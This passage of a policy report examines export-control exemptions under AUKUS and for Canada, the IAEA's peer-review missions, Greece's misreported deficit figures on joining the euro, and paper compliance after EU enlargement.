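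Congress required some of the exclusions, including large rockets and drones, certain toxins and biological agents, and equipment for designing and testing nuclear weapons. The US State Department added others. Its interim rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), dropped several exclusions proposed in the May draft, such as a general one for source code, and added some new ones, including certain classified electronics for intelligence work and design methods for crewed submarines. One commenter objected that the entry on submarine technology would disrupt the work AUKUS was created for. The department replied that it still needed to review those transfers to protect critical technologies.

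McCaul thought the list of excluded items was far too long. Export Compliance Daily's *New AUKUS Defense Trade Exemption to Take Effect Sept. 1* (2024) quotes his view that Congress had intended to exclude "only a handful of items". Two people who commented on the draft instead opposed the whole exemption because they feared it would lead to unsecured trade in munitions.

By the end of 2025, more than 700 Australian and British entities had become authorised users. Over three months, the State Department compared licence requests for the two countries with the excluded list and found that the list would have barred about 18% of them from the exemption. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, within the legal targets of 30 days for applications related to government-to-government agreements and 45 days for others.

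The 18% is a share of requests, so it could include many minor items or a few essential to a submarine programme. It also does not measure how much trade now takes place without a licence. The final rule gives no total for that trade, and companies that use the exemption file no application for the department to count. One commenter described enrolment for the exemption as burdensome, lengthy and inconsistent among the three countries, and another said that British firms were still unclear about the process. The department answered that it had since simplified the terms and that Britain had issued more guidance.

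The department left the excluded list unchanged in the final rule of December 2025, but promised to review it every year for the first five years. It also added a second exemption, for contractors who support the three countries' armed forces. The original exemption applied only within the partners' borders, so it did not cover a contractor repairing equipment for troops deployed elsewhere. The new exemption applies to equipment that first left the United States under a licence or other approval.

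In 2026 the State Department began shortening the munitions list. A September rule removed certain uncrewed underwater vehicles from the list, effective 19 October, according to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026). National Law Review's *Proposed Rule on Broad Revisions to ITAR and its U.S. Munitions List* (2026) reports that a broader proposal, issued on 1 October, would also narrow the controls on equipment for military submersibles. Items removed from the list generally come under the Commerce Department's export rules. Perkins Coie's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade* (2026) notes that these rules now treat Australia and Britain largely as they treat Canada. Australia and Britain may therefore gain easier access to some submarine technology even if the excluded list does not change.

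### The cost to Australian researchers and firms

The deemed-export offence worried universities and employers most because it applies to conversations and emails that never leave the country. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills (2024) warned that the new offences "cast a wide net of potential liability". A Melbourne laboratory that develops sonar may now need a permit before it shares controlled design data with a doctoral student in the same building.

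Whether Australia restricts sharing controlled technology with someone inside the country depends largely on that person's nationality. Citizens and permanent residents count as Australian. The Australian Department of Defence's *Can I supply DSGL technology to a non-exempt foreign person within Australia* (2024) explains that other people are exempt if they come from a country on an approved list, or hold a security clearance from Australia, Britain, the United States, Canada or New Zealand. Ai Group, an employers' association, advises companies to audit their controlled goods and "assess workforce demographics" to find where internal transfers might break the law. In practice, managers have to know their colleagues' nationalities before deciding who may see a controlled file.

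The burden also falls partly on people who get nothing in return. A defence company that trades with American firms needs fewer licences, which can help offset its new compliance costs. But a university group whose partners are in Asia is subject to the same offences and may never use the exemption.

The government formally replied that it had consulted those affected. According to the explanatory statement by the Australian Government (2024), defence officials used export, border and research-funding data to identify exporters and researchers, then asked how each proposal would affect them. They say they used the answers to balance security against the effect on industry and research. The exceptions in the law were more useful to the critics. Parliament exempted fundamental research, which broadly means work that researchers intend to publish and can disclose without breaching security restrictions.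 Companies and universities also had six months after the law commenced to obtain permits before the offences applied. Applied projects with confidential results remain the hardest cases, and AUKUS is likely to produce many of them.

### How Canada lost part of its exemption

An exemption dating from 1954 let Canada receive most unclassified American defence goods without a licence. In April 1999 the State Department sharply narrowed it after concluding that goods were travelling through Canada to countries that could not have bought them directly. GAO's *Defense Trade* (2002), a review by the US Congress's audit office, lists the 19 criminal investigations and seizures behind that decision.

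Three of the 19 cases were diversions, to China, Iran and Pakistan, and the other 16 were attempted diversions or technical violations. A Chinese national set up a Canadian company, used the exemption to buy a long-range infrared camera and shipped it to China, then ordered 400 more. Someone sent 58 armoured vehicles, originally sold to the Canadian armed forces, through Europe to Iran. The Canadian plant of a major American defence company supplied communication systems to Pakistan, although the State Department had refused to allow that export. Exporters themselves also reported 23 improper uses of the exemption.

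These cases do not show how common diversion was, because GAO does not compare them with the total volume of trade and undetected cases are missing. They were still enough to make Canada negotiate. Canada extended its controls to everything on the US Munitions List, created a register of people and companies allowed to receive American items, and required US approval before anyone passed them on. The United States restored part of the exemption on 30 May 2001, just over two years after narrowing it. The Government of Canada's *Key events that shaped the Controlled Goods Program* describes the exemption as "substantially regained", but the United States continued to exclude missile technology and added new exclusions, including much infrared equipment.

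Congress wrote the older standard in 2000, during the talks with Canada, and later used it for AUKUS. It covers several of the same weaknesses, including unauthorised re-exports, goods that only one country controlled, and access by foreign nationals. The authorised users under AUKUS resemble the companies on Canada's register.

Comparable laws would not have solved all the problems GAO found, though, because some lay in how the United States ran its own export controls. Technology can be lost even under identical laws if neither country checks what companies send, and US Customs inspected less than 1% of exports. Only about 400 of its 7,500 inspectors worked on export enforcement. The State Department gave different answers about whether the same kind of ammunition powder needed a licence. GAO concluded that an exemption shifts much of the work of checking a transaction from the government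 to the exporter, and recommended that the department apply the lessons in its ongoing talks with Britain and Australia.

The United States could put pressure on Canada after granting access because it alone controlled the exemption. The president can likewise suspend a partner's AUKUS exemption if the partner's controls are no longer comparable to US controls and a substantial change in circumstances makes suspension necessary to protect vital US interests. He can also suspend it if the partner withdraws its own exemption for American exports. The State Department appears to have a simpler option, since it can add items to the excluded list by changing its regulations, much as it narrowed Canada's access in 1999.

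## IAEA peer-review missions on nuclear security and safety

Australia and Britain had much to gain from the American review of their export controls, because a positive finding brought the exemption. The IAEA's peer-review missions also examine how states protect sensitive material, but a poor result has very few consequences for the host state. Experts from several countries visit at the state's invitation and compare its practice with agreed international guidance. The IAEA's main peer-review mission for security is the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which it set up in 1995. IPPAS covers the protection of nuclear and other radioactive material against theft and sabotage.

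### From the request to the site visit

A mission begins when a government writes to the IAEA to ask for one. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) put the whole process, from the request to the final report, at nine to twelve months. The government chooses what the team will review from five modules:

- the national system of laws, regulators and agencies
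- nuclear facilities
- transport
- radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals and mines
- information and computer security

The IAEA recommends starting with the national system. A country that has radioactive sources but no nuclear material might ask only for the last two modules. In *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025), the IAEA said it was developing a sixth module, on accounting for nuclear material.

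Three or four months before the mission, an IAEA official and the team leader travel to the host country for a preparatory meeting. They agree with the government on which sites the team will visit, whom it will interview and how it will handle its notes. The IAEA picks the experts from its member states, but the host sees their biographies and must approve each person. At least a month before the experts arrive, the host sends them its nuclear security laws, its regulations and a description of the agencies involved. The IAEA also suggests that the host assess itself beforehand, using the same sample questions as the team.

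The team normally spends ten working days in the country. It reads documents, interviews officials and plant staff, and watches how guards and equipment work in practice. The guidelines call the interviews "possibly the most important part" of the mission and warn the experts not to turn them into an interrogation. The experts meet each day to compare findings and decide what they still need to ask. They also check one another's written notes.

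The IAEA added a computer security module to its nuclear security reviews in 2012, and its article *Beyond physical protection* reports that countries have increasingly requested it since. The module focuses on the computers that run alarms, cameras, door locks and other protective systems. Reviewers ask for an inventory of these computers and check that each is where it is listed. They ask which systems staff can reach from outside the site and why, and what happens to employees' access when they change jobs. They also ask whether the plant simulates attacks on its own networks, and may ask for its record of past intrusions. An expert can learn a lot from the answers in a few days, because a plant that has never tested its defences will have no test results to show.

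The host decides how much sensitive information to release. A team may never see the "design basis threat", the official description of the attackers a plant must be able to withstand, or learn how long the fences and doors would delay them. The guidelines therefore acknowledge that a team may be unable to judge whether a plant's protection would work. The team reviews how the operator and the regulator test that protection, and suggests improvements to their methods.

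### The report and its readers

The team sorts its findings into three types. A recommendation is an improvement the host should make, and the team must base it on the main security treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, or on the IAEA's higher-level guidance. A suggestion is a useful addition or a better way of working, which the team can draw from more detailed guidance or from good practice elsewhere. A good practice is an arrangement that goes beyond international requirements and that other countries could copy.

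Before the experts leave, they discuss a working draft with the host government, which can correct misunderstandings and comment on the wording. They hand over a revised draft at a final meeting, and the government has four weeks to send comments. The IAEA then gives the government one copy of the finished report and keeps one, marked highly confidential. It will not show the report to anyone else without the government's express permission, and the experts' sensitive notes are returned or destroyed. The government may carry out the recommendations or ignore them.

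Other states mostly hear about what the host does well. Since 2016 the IAEA has kept a database of good practices, which now has more than 500 entries. It adds an entry only with the host's permission, and only officials designated by their governments can read the database. There is no equivalent database of common faults, although other countries might learn more from one.

The mission to Pakistan, from 28 September to 9 October 2026, shows how little the public learns from these missions. According to Rediff's *IAEA clean chit for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026), the IAEA announced that Pakistan had a "robust nuclear security regime" and had applied it appropriately "at the facility visited", which was the country's oldest power reactor, in Karachi. The reactor closed in 2021 and still has spent fuel on site. The team also made recommendations, but the IAEA did not publish them. Rediff's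 headline is misleading because the team visited one closed civilian plant and did not examine Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

The seven-member team in Pakistan included a Chinese expert. The Associated Press of Pakistan reports in *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to nuclear safety, security at IAEA Board of Governors* that Pakistani experts took part in a mission to China the same year. Experts who review each other's countries, after each host has approved the team, have some reason to be polite. Nothing suggests that either team was lenient, but outsiders cannot compare the two reports to check.

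### Missions and follow-ups

The IAEA has carried out 112 IPPAS missions, including the one to Pakistan. The first were to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996, and by 2025 more than 60 countries had hosted at least one. Countries with large nuclear industries also invite missions. Nuclear Engineering International describes an 11-day mission to the United States, in which nine experts reviewed the national system and visited a reactor-physics facility at Sandia National Laboratories. By comparison, IAEA inspectors made nearly 3,000 field verifications under safeguards in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

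The IAEA recommends a follow-up mission after three to five years, with as many of the original experts as possible. The experts ask what the host has done about each recommendation, whether it has evaluated the changes and what is still unresolved. Britain, for example, hosted a mission to the Sellafield nuclear site and the port of Barrow in 2011 and a follow-up in February 2016, according to Daily Energy Insider's *IAEA missions seek to improve nuclear security*.

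Most hosts do not seem to ask for a follow-up mission. By November 2014, 15 of the service's 63 missions had been follow-ups. The IAEA put the count at 22 of 96 when the service marked its 25th year. Both counts work out to about three follow-ups for every ten other missions. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because some recent hosts were not yet due for a follow-up.

### Reviews of power plants and newcomer countries

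The IAEA runs similar missions on safety, which concerns accidents rather than deliberate attacks. An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) visits a nuclear power plant and checks how staff run it against the IAEA's safety standards. The findings take the same three forms as in IPPAS. As the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) notes, some findings cover matters that a regulator would struggle to write into law, such as leadership and attitudes to safety.

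Follow-up is a standard part of an OSART review. In 2017 a team examined the first reactor of the United Arab Emirates' nuclear plant, three years before it began operating. A later team concluded that the operator had resolved every finding, including weaknesses in how managers supervised work and how staff learned from past events, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA finds operational safety enhanced at UAE plant*.

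The IAEA studied 35 OSART follow-up missions from 2012 to 2018 and found that plants had resolved, or were making satisfactory progress on, more than 95% of the findings. Most follow-ups took place about 18 months after the original mission. That is a high rate for voluntary advice, but it combines finished and unfinished work. Plants that intend to ignore the advice are also unlikely to invite the team back, and the IAEA was assessing its own service.

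The Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR), which the IAEA launched in 2009, is for countries that are considering or building their first nuclear power plant. It covers 19 issues, including the legal framework, the regulator, safeguards, the electricity grid, finance, staff training and radioactive waste. The IAEA divides a country's preparation into three phases. By the end of phase 1, the country should know enough to decide whether it wants nuclear power. By the end of phase 2, it should be ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract for a plant, and by the end of phase 3, to commission and operate one.

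A country hosting an INIR mission first evaluates itself against the conditions for its phase. The visiting team then judges whether each condition needs significant action, minor action or none. The phases resemble the EU's benchmarks for candidate states, but a government can move to the next phase without the team's approval, and can sign a reactor contract while significant actions are outstanding.

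| | IPPAS | OSART | INIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Protection against theft and sabotage | Operation of a power plant | Readiness for a first power plant |
| Measured against | Security treaties and IAEA guidance | IAEA safety standards | 19 issues in three phases |
| Missions so far | 112 | More than 200 | More than 30 |
| Follow-up | Recommended after three to five years | Standard, usually within two years | On request |
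| Report | Confidential unless the host agrees to release it | Normally public after 90 days unless the host objects | Normally public after 90 days unless the host objects |

None of these missions is an inspection. The IPPAS guidelines distinguish the service from "a regulatory inspection or an audit". The experts cannot order a plant to change anything, and the host does not receive a certificate or a pass mark. A state can join the IAEA without hosting a mission, and many members have no nuclear power plants. A government that cites a mission as proof that its facilities are secure is claiming more than the team set out to establish.

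### Candour and consequences

The IAEA keeps missions voluntary and confidential partly so that hosts will talk about their problems. Hosts also have practical reasons to be open. Raja Raja Adnan, then the IAEA's director of nuclear security, called follow-up help, such as training and technical support, an essential feature of IPPAS, and a host cannot ask for help with a fault it hides. A regulator may even want the fault included in the team's report. APSN's *IAEA SSAC Advisory Service Missions (ISSAS)*, from a network of Asia-Pacific safeguards bodies, describes a related service that reviews how states account for nuclear material, and notes that the report gives the host an IAEA-backed document to use as "leverage towards national decision makers". An underfunded regulator, for example, can show such a report to its finance ministry.

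These incentives change if a state's admission to an institution depends on the report. Suppose admission is worth 100 to a candidate state, and its officials know of a serious fault that reviewers could miss. If they reveal it, they get help worth 10, but their chance of admission falls by 30 percentage points, so they lose 20 overall. If they hide it and the reviewers find it, the chance falls by 60 points. Hiding the fault therefore carries an expected loss of 60 times the probability of discovery, and officials do better to reveal it only if that probability is above one in three. In a confidential mission with no bearing on admission, they would gain 10 by revealing it and lose nothing.

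A review with consequences can still produce candour if the reviewers have a good chance of discovering concealment and punish it more heavily than the fault itself. IPPAS is poorly suited to this because its teams visit sites agreed in advance, for about two weeks, and see only the sensitive documents that the host chooses to show them. An institution that used such missions to decide on admission would lose much of the hosts' openness without gaining an inspector's powers. The size of that loss is hard to estimate because successfully hidden faults do not appear in anyone's records.

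Letting hosts publish confidential reviews would give the public some benefit from them. Members of an institution could also ask a candidate to share an existing report, which the IAEA allows if the host agrees. But if states with good reports publish them, outsiders will start to assume that the others have something to hide. Hosts will then feel pressure to publish, and the next one will be more careful about what it tells the review team. The problem is smaller for security than for safety, because a government can reasonably refuse to publish a list of weak points that might help an attacker, so outsiders can infer little from its refusal.

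Governments can also make reviews compulsory by law or treaty. The EU's nuclear safety directive, as amended in 2014, requires each member state to assess its regulatory system at least every ten years and invite an international peer review of relevant parts of it. At least every six years, the members also review one another on a single technical topic and publish the main results. They began with the ageing of reactors in 2017 and turned to fire protection in 2023. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a worldwide treaty, governments submit national reports for the other parties to review, most recently in April 2026.

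*International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2019) proposes making security reviews on the IPPAS model general and sustainable. Compulsory review has a clear advantage, because the states with most to hide cannot avoid it by never inviting reviewers. Weak answers are also easier to spot when all states answer the same question at the same time. But a state can host reviewers as required and still tell them very little. The EU's reviews may work partly because no member can lose its place over the result, an assurance that candidates for admission do not have.

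An institution could instead use separate teams to advise and assess a candidate. The first team would visit in confidence and help the candidate find and fix its faults. The second team would later decide, without seeing the first team's report, whether the candidate met the conditions. It would need much wider access than an IPPAS team has. The OECD and the EU combine the two jobs, so a candidate that asks for help with a problem also reveals it to its examiner.

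Keeping the two teams apart would be difficult. Few people have the expertise, and many of them work for the governments that will later vote on admission. IPPAS experts sign a promise of confidentiality, but a candidate might doubt that they would keep a serious weakness from their own governments. Where admission needs every member's consent, a single leak could keep the candidate out. The institution would also have to decide in advance what advisers should do if they found a danger too urgent to keep secret, and any exception to confidentiality would give the candidate a reason to hide its worst faults.

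## Greece's entry to the euro area on misreported figures

Greece adopted the euro on 1 January 2001. Its government had reported a budget deficit of 1.6% of GDP for 1999, well under the 3% limit, but in 2004 a new government accepted that the true figure was about 3.4%. The officials who reviewed Greece compared its public finances with precise limits, but they relied on numbers that the Greek government compiled, much as an IAEA team sees only what its host chooses to show.

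### The Maastricht criteria

A state that adopts the euro is already an EU member, so this is a second admission with its own review. The entry conditions come from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 19 June 2000* (2000) applied them to Greece as follows:

| Criterion | Test | Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | At most 1.5 percentage points above the average of the three EU states with the lowest inflation | 2.0%, against a limit of 2.4% |
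| Public finances | No Council decision in force that the state has an excessive deficit | Council lifted its decision in December 1999 |
| Exchange rate | Two years in the European exchange-rate mechanism without severe tensions or a devaluation of the state's own choosing | Met |
| Long-term interest rates | At most 2 points above the average of the same three states | 6.4%, against a limit of 7.2% |

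Reviewers could check exchange rates and interest rates in the financial markets, but they depended on the government's own accounts for the public finances. The EU limits deficits to 3% of GDP and debt to 60%, though a state may exceed the debt limit if its debt is falling towards 60% fast enough. Greek debt was 104.4% of GDP. Noyer (2000), in *Presentation of the ECB Convergence Report 2000*, expressed the European Central Bank's "ongoing concern" about this debt because it was falling only slowly, even though Greece was selling state companies and running large surpluses before interest payments.

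Greece's reported deficit fell from 10.2% of GDP in 1995 to 1.6% in 1999, according to the Commission's assessment, which the CVCE archive reproduces. In December 1999, when the Council lifted its finding that Greece had an excessive deficit, the latest full-year figure was 2.5%, for 1998. The 1998 and 1999 figures therefore both mattered to Greece's admission.

Greece asked for a review in March 2000. The Commission and the European Central Bank reported that spring, and on 19 June the Council found that Greece met all four criteria. It decided by qualified majority, so no single member could have kept Greece out.

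### What Greece left out

Greece's next government took office in spring 2004 and ordered an audit of the public finances. By September it had raised the reported deficit for 2003 from 1.7% to 4.6% of GDP. Eurostat, the Commission's statistical office, then went back over the years on which Greece had qualified. Eurostat's *Revision of the Greek Government Deficit and Debt Figures* (2004) gives the corrections, shown here as percentages of GDP:

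| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit before the revision | 4.03 | 2.46 | 1.77 |
| Military equipment | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Capital injections into state companies | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Postponed interest | 1.02 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Payments through DEKA, a state holding company | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Company debts taken over by the state | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| EU grants | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.24 |
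| Interest on convertible bonds | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Revised deficit | 6.61 | 4.28 | 3.44 |

The reported 1999 deficit was 1.8% before this revision because Greece had already raised the figure slightly in September 2000. Estimates have risen further since 2004, and *The Greek data crises* puts the 1999 deficit at 5.8%.

The largest correction for 1999 was to military spending. Under EU rules, weapons count as spending when the army receives them. Earlier payments are advances to the manufacturer and do not yet add to the deficit. In 2002 Greek officials told Eurostat that they had full information on deliveries. Two years later they admitted that the statistical service and the finance ministry had received no delivery information since 1997, so most weapons bought with borrowed money had never been counted in the deficit. In 1999 the government paid €1,905 million for military equipment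 but recorded only €932 million.

Money that a government puts into a state company adds to the deficit if it covers losses, but not if it buys shares that the government expects to pay dividends. In 1998 Greece put €1,415 million into state companies and recorded all of it as share purchases, although some of the companies were heavily indebted and had lost money for years.

The government had also agreed with several banks, most of which it owned, to postpone the interest on some of its bonds and add it to the amount it owed. In 1997 this kept €990 million, about 1% of GDP, out of the deficit.

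Greece also overstated the surplus of its social security funds, by €2.8 billion in total, but only for 2001 to 2003, after it had joined the euro area. In March 2004 it reported how much the funds had spent on shares in the previous two years, but a representative of the Bank of Greece later admitted having "no idea where such figures were coming from".

### Misreporting or a change of rules

Costas Simitis, who was prime minister when Greece joined, and his ministers have argued that changes in accounting methods produced much of the revision. The EU introduced a new accounting system in March 2000, and in 2004 Greece began to record spending on weapons when it paid for them instead of when they arrived.

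The new system was stricter about capital injections. Eurostat concluded in 2004 that this had made little difference, because EU grants had paid for most of the Greek injections and the old rules already treated such money as spending. But its own estimate from March 2000, three months before the Council's decision, suggests a larger effect. Eurostat then expected the new rules to raise the 1998 deficit from 2.5% to 3.2%, so they could account for 0.7 of the 1.8 points that Greece later added for that year. Even without any correction for capital injections, the revised 1998 deficit is 3.3%, so defending the original figure requires rejecting other corrections as well.

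The argument about weapons is stronger, at least for 1999. Without the military correction, that year's deficit would have been 2.6%. If a little over half of the added spending was for equipment that arrived later, Greece would have met the 3% limit. Nobody could test this because the officials who compiled the accounts had no delivery records. Most member states also recorded payments instead of deliveries, because their own delivery data were secret or hard to obtain.

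Accounting methods do not explain why Greece failed to record much of this spending in any year, or why its officials gave Eurostat assurances that turned out to be false. In 1996, for example, they agreed to count as spending the company debts that the state took over. The following March they removed these debts from the figures for earlier years without telling Eurostat. It is uncertain whether Greece exceeded the limit in 1999, but there is little doubt that it misreported its deficits.

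### The Goldman Sachs swaps

The Council admitted Greece to the euro area in June 2000. The investment bank Goldman Sachs states that Greece entered into swaps with it later, in December 2000 and June 2001. These dates contradict the many accounts that say the bank helped Greece to qualify for the euro by hiding some of its debt. IBTimes UK, for instance, wrote that the transactions were meant to help Greece meet the debt criterion for joining.

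Greece had borrowed in dollars and yen, and EU rules required it to convert those debts into euros at the year-end exchange rate. Through currency swaps with Goldman Sachs, Greece exchanged its foreign-currency payments for payments in euros, using an older exchange rate that was more favourable than the market rate. If a dollar debt was worth €110 at the market rate but €95 at the swap rate, Greece could report €15 less debt. Goldman Sachs lost the difference on these swaps, and Greece repaid it through a second, long-term swap, so the arrangement worked much like a loan.

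The swaps reduced reported debt by €2.367 billion, from 105.3% to 103.7% of GDP. Both figures were far above 60%, and the Council had already accepted a debt of 104.4%. Goldman Sachs and the Greek government say the swaps followed Eurostat's rules at the time. Eurostat changed those rules in 2008 to count such swaps as debt, according to *Greek woes focus attention on role of Eurostat*. Eurostat says it learned of the Greek swaps only in early 2010, but Central Banking's *Eurostat continues to deny knowledge of Greece-Goldman swaps* points out that *Risk* magazine had written about them in 2003.

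### Why the reviewers approved the figures

Eurostat could question Greek officials and visit Athens, but it could not audit the accounts. It wrote in 2004 that the quality of the data depended largely on the "administrative ability, good will, good faith and co-operative spirit" of the member states. As in an OECD review, the candidate first reported on its own compliance, and Eurostat had no independent source to check that report against.

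Eurostat noticed many of the problems. In 1996 it told Greece that the Greek estimates of military spending were unsatisfactory. In 1997 it questioned the status of DEKA, a company the government had created that year. By 1998 it was asking why the social security surplus was so large. Greek officials usually promised to correct the figures or send more information, and Eurostat sometimes closed the matter on the basis of that promise. Eurostat's senior managers also seem to have let Greece count half of its capital injections as spending because exact information was missing. Eurostat later found no written record of that decision.

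The published debt figures contained another warning. Before the 2004 revision, they showed Greek debt rising by €6.7 billion in 1999, although the deficit was only €2.0 billion. Such a gap can be innocent, because a government may borrow to buy shares, or its foreign debts may grow when its currency falls. Even the corrected figures leave a gap of €3.8 billion. But the original gap, about 4% of GDP, gave reviewers good reason to ask what the borrowed money had paid for.

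The member governments had political reasons not to press the matter. In 1998 they had admitted Italy and Belgium with larger debts than Greece's, which made it hard to refuse Greece over its debt. Italy had also used a similar currency swap in 1997, according to the *Risk* article *Revealed*. This is only circumstantial evidence about the decision in 2000, but the governments' response to the scandal supports the same conclusion.

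In December 2004 the European Commission (2004) found weaknesses in Greek reporting, in Eurostat's handling of the data and in the system as a whole. It then proposed regular in-depth visits to every member state and a general duty to give Eurostat the information it requested. In 2005 the governments agreed only to visits in exceptional cases, limited to "the purely statistical domain". France and Germany had also broken the deficit limit and had avoided the next step towards sanctions in 2003, so Greece was not the only country with reason to prefer weak inspections.

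DW's *Greece Admits Breaking Rules* (2004) reports that the finance minister, Giorgos Alogoskoufis, admitted in November 2004 that Greece's deficit had been above 3% in every year since 1999, but that Commission officials said its euro membership was not in question. The Commission began legal proceedings over the statistics and closed them in 2007.

### The second round of revisions

In April 2009 Greece reported a 2008 deficit of 5.0% of GDP. It raised the figure to 5.6% on 2 October, two days before an election, and to 7.7% on 21 October, after the government had changed. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) found that this time the misreporting had been deliberate. Eurostat had made ten visits and expressed five reservations about Greek data since 2004 without uncovering the full extent of the interference. It had asked about unpaid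 hospital bills before accepting the April figures, and Greece had sent official health ministry documents to certify them. The Commission concluded that roughly €1 billion of hospital debts was missing.

The upward revisions were not fully reliable either. The new finance ministry told the statistical service to add €2.5 billion of hospital debts to the 2008 figures without evidence that they belonged in that year, and the head of the service complained to Eurostat of political interference. Ministers could evidently raise or lower the figures, depending on which year's deficit they wanted to be large.

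The government also raised its forecast of the 2009 deficit from 3.7% to 12.5% of GDP. The recession and election-year spending had made the earlier forecast out of date, so much of the increase was not a correction of false statistics. MNI (2010), a financial news agency, reported a first official result of 13.6% in April 2010. Eurostat published a figure of 15.4% that November.

### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

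Andreas Georgiou, a former International Monetary Fund official, was responsible for the 15.4% figure. In August 2010 he had become head of ELSTAT, the independent authority that replaced the old statistical service. Eurostat accepted his figures without reservation, but critics in Greece accused him of inflating the deficit to justify the harsh terms of the country's international loans. Prosecutors charged him in 2013, and the courts finally dropped that charge in 2019.

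In 2017 an appeals court gave Georgiou a suspended two-year sentence for a different offence, sending the 2009 figures to Eurostat without first asking ELSTAT's board to approve them. The EU's code of practice for statistics gives the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for such decisions. He was therefore convicted for following the code, which shows that legal independence can give a statistician only limited protection from national courts. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair trial, because the Greek supreme court had not explained why it refused to refer a question of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice.

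### New powers, fines and Bulgaria's entry

In July 2010, the governments amended the regulation on deficit statistics to give Eurostat stronger powers (European Commission, *Quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010*, 2011). If Eurostat suspects serious problems, it can now examine the accounts of public bodies at every level of government. It also asks every member state twice a year to declare any swaps like the Greek ones.

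Since 2011 the Council has been able to fine a euro-area state up to 0.2% of its GDP for misrepresenting its deficit or debt, deliberately or through serious negligence. It fined Spain €18.93 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts, and Austria €26.82 million in 2018 over the debts of the province of Salzburg. Both fines were for negligence and far below the maximum. The cases show that Eurostat can now trace errors to a single region, but the fines are too small to deter a government with much to gain from hiding a large deficit. A state that has not yet adopted the euro cannot be fined this way, so the main penalty for a candidate is still refusal of entry.

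Bulgaria, which adopted the euro on 1 January 2026, narrowly met the deficit and inflation limits. When the Commission and the European Central Bank reported on it in June 2025, its 2024 deficit was 3.0% of GDP, at the limit, and its inflation was 2.7% against a limit of 2.8%. Even a small error could have affected the result. A hidden deficit would have been less dangerous than in Greece, because Bulgaria's debt was only about 24% of GDP. Bulgarian officials still compiled the budget figures, but Eurostat had the power to examine the accounts behind them. The European Central Bank's review also covered the legal independence of the national statistical office.

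## Laws adopted but not applied, and the assistance offered

A candidate can mislead reviewers with true information as well as with false figures like those Greece gave the EU. Montenegrin law limits court presidents to two terms, but the country's Judicial Council reappointed seven of them for a third consecutive term, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU support for the rule of law in the Western Balkans* (2022). A reviewer who read only the law would have seen the limit and missed the reappointments.

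### What counts as paper compliance

Paper compliance means that a country has brought the required laws into force and set up the required bodies, but its authorities regularly fail to apply the laws when relevant cases arise. An unused law does not by itself show paper compliance, because a country where nobody smuggles nuclear material will have no convictions for smuggling it.

Other problems can look similar to a reviewer:

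| Problem | What the reviewer sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper compliance | A real law, accurately described | Cases, inspections and penalties |
| False data | Figures that meet the condition | Access to the records behind them |
| Lack of capacity | A real law with few results | Staff numbers, budgets and backlogs |
| Reversal after entry | A law that works until admission | Monitoring after admission |

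Lack of capacity is the hardest to separate from paper compliance. A government short of inspectors might apply the law if it had more, and money and training would then help. But a government that finds a law inconvenient can also understaff the inspectorate on purpose. One clue is how it staffs other offices. If the tax authority has plenty of staff and the anti-corruption agency has six people, the shortage is probably deliberate.

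Dimitrova (2010), in *The new member states of the EU in the aftermath of enlargement*, distinguishes "rules-on-the-books" from "rules-in-use", the practices officials follow. She argues that after entry, officials, politicians and the business networks close to them bargain again over the bodies the EU made their country create. They may make a new body work, abolish it or leave it as an "empty shell". Slovakia and Poland, for example, abolished the civil service authorities they had set up before joining.

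Dimitrova offers a framework for research and says there was not yet enough evidence to show how many of the new rules had been adopted but not applied. Because everyday practice is hard to study on a large scale, she suggests checking whether a government has written the secondary laws, manuals and plans that a new rule needs. The lack of these documents suggests that the rule is not being applied, but their existence is weaker evidence that it is, since a ministry can write a manual and then ignore it.

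### The dispute over the countries that joined in 2004

The newer members' good infringement record, which puzzled Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, was already visible in the first years after the 2004 enlargement. When the European Commission believes that a member is breaking EU law, it sends a letter, then a formal warning called a reasoned opinion, and may then refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. Sedelmeier (2009), in *Post-Accession Compliance in the Enlarged European Union*, counted the warnings and referrals from 2005 to 2009. He left out 2004 because cases take time to build up, so including that year would have made the new members' record look better than it was. Apart from the Czech Republic and Poland, the new members did better than almost all the older ones.

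He then tested two reasons why this good record might be temporary. The first was that candidates had adopted a large body of EU law before entry, so they might fall behind only on directives with later deadlines. If so, those directives should make up a larger share of the new members' infringements than of the older members'. The average share was about 48% in both groups.

The accession treaty also had a safeguard clause that let the Commission act against a new member during its first three years if that member seriously disrupted the EU's internal market. Compliance did not generally worsen after the clause expired in May 2007, which suggests that fear of the clause does not explain the good record. The eight post-communist members received about a fifth fewer warnings per year in 2007–2009 than in the two years before, though Poland, the main exception, received 38% more. Warnings to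 the older members fell by about two-fifths, so the clause may still have had some effect.

Börzel and Sedelmeier found that new members complied better than old ones after three of the EU's four enlargement rounds, including the one in 2004. Only the southern enlargement of the 1980s led to a substantial rise in non-compliance.

Research on workplaces found that laws were applied much less well. In *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?*, Falkner and Treib (2007) studied three EU directives, one on working time and two on equal treatment, in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia. Their team interviewed officials and held discussions with the people the laws affected. The four governments had passed most of the required laws on time and more correctly than the older members. But in practice, hospital staff worked far beyond the legal hours, and employers avoided hiring young women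 who might become pregnant.

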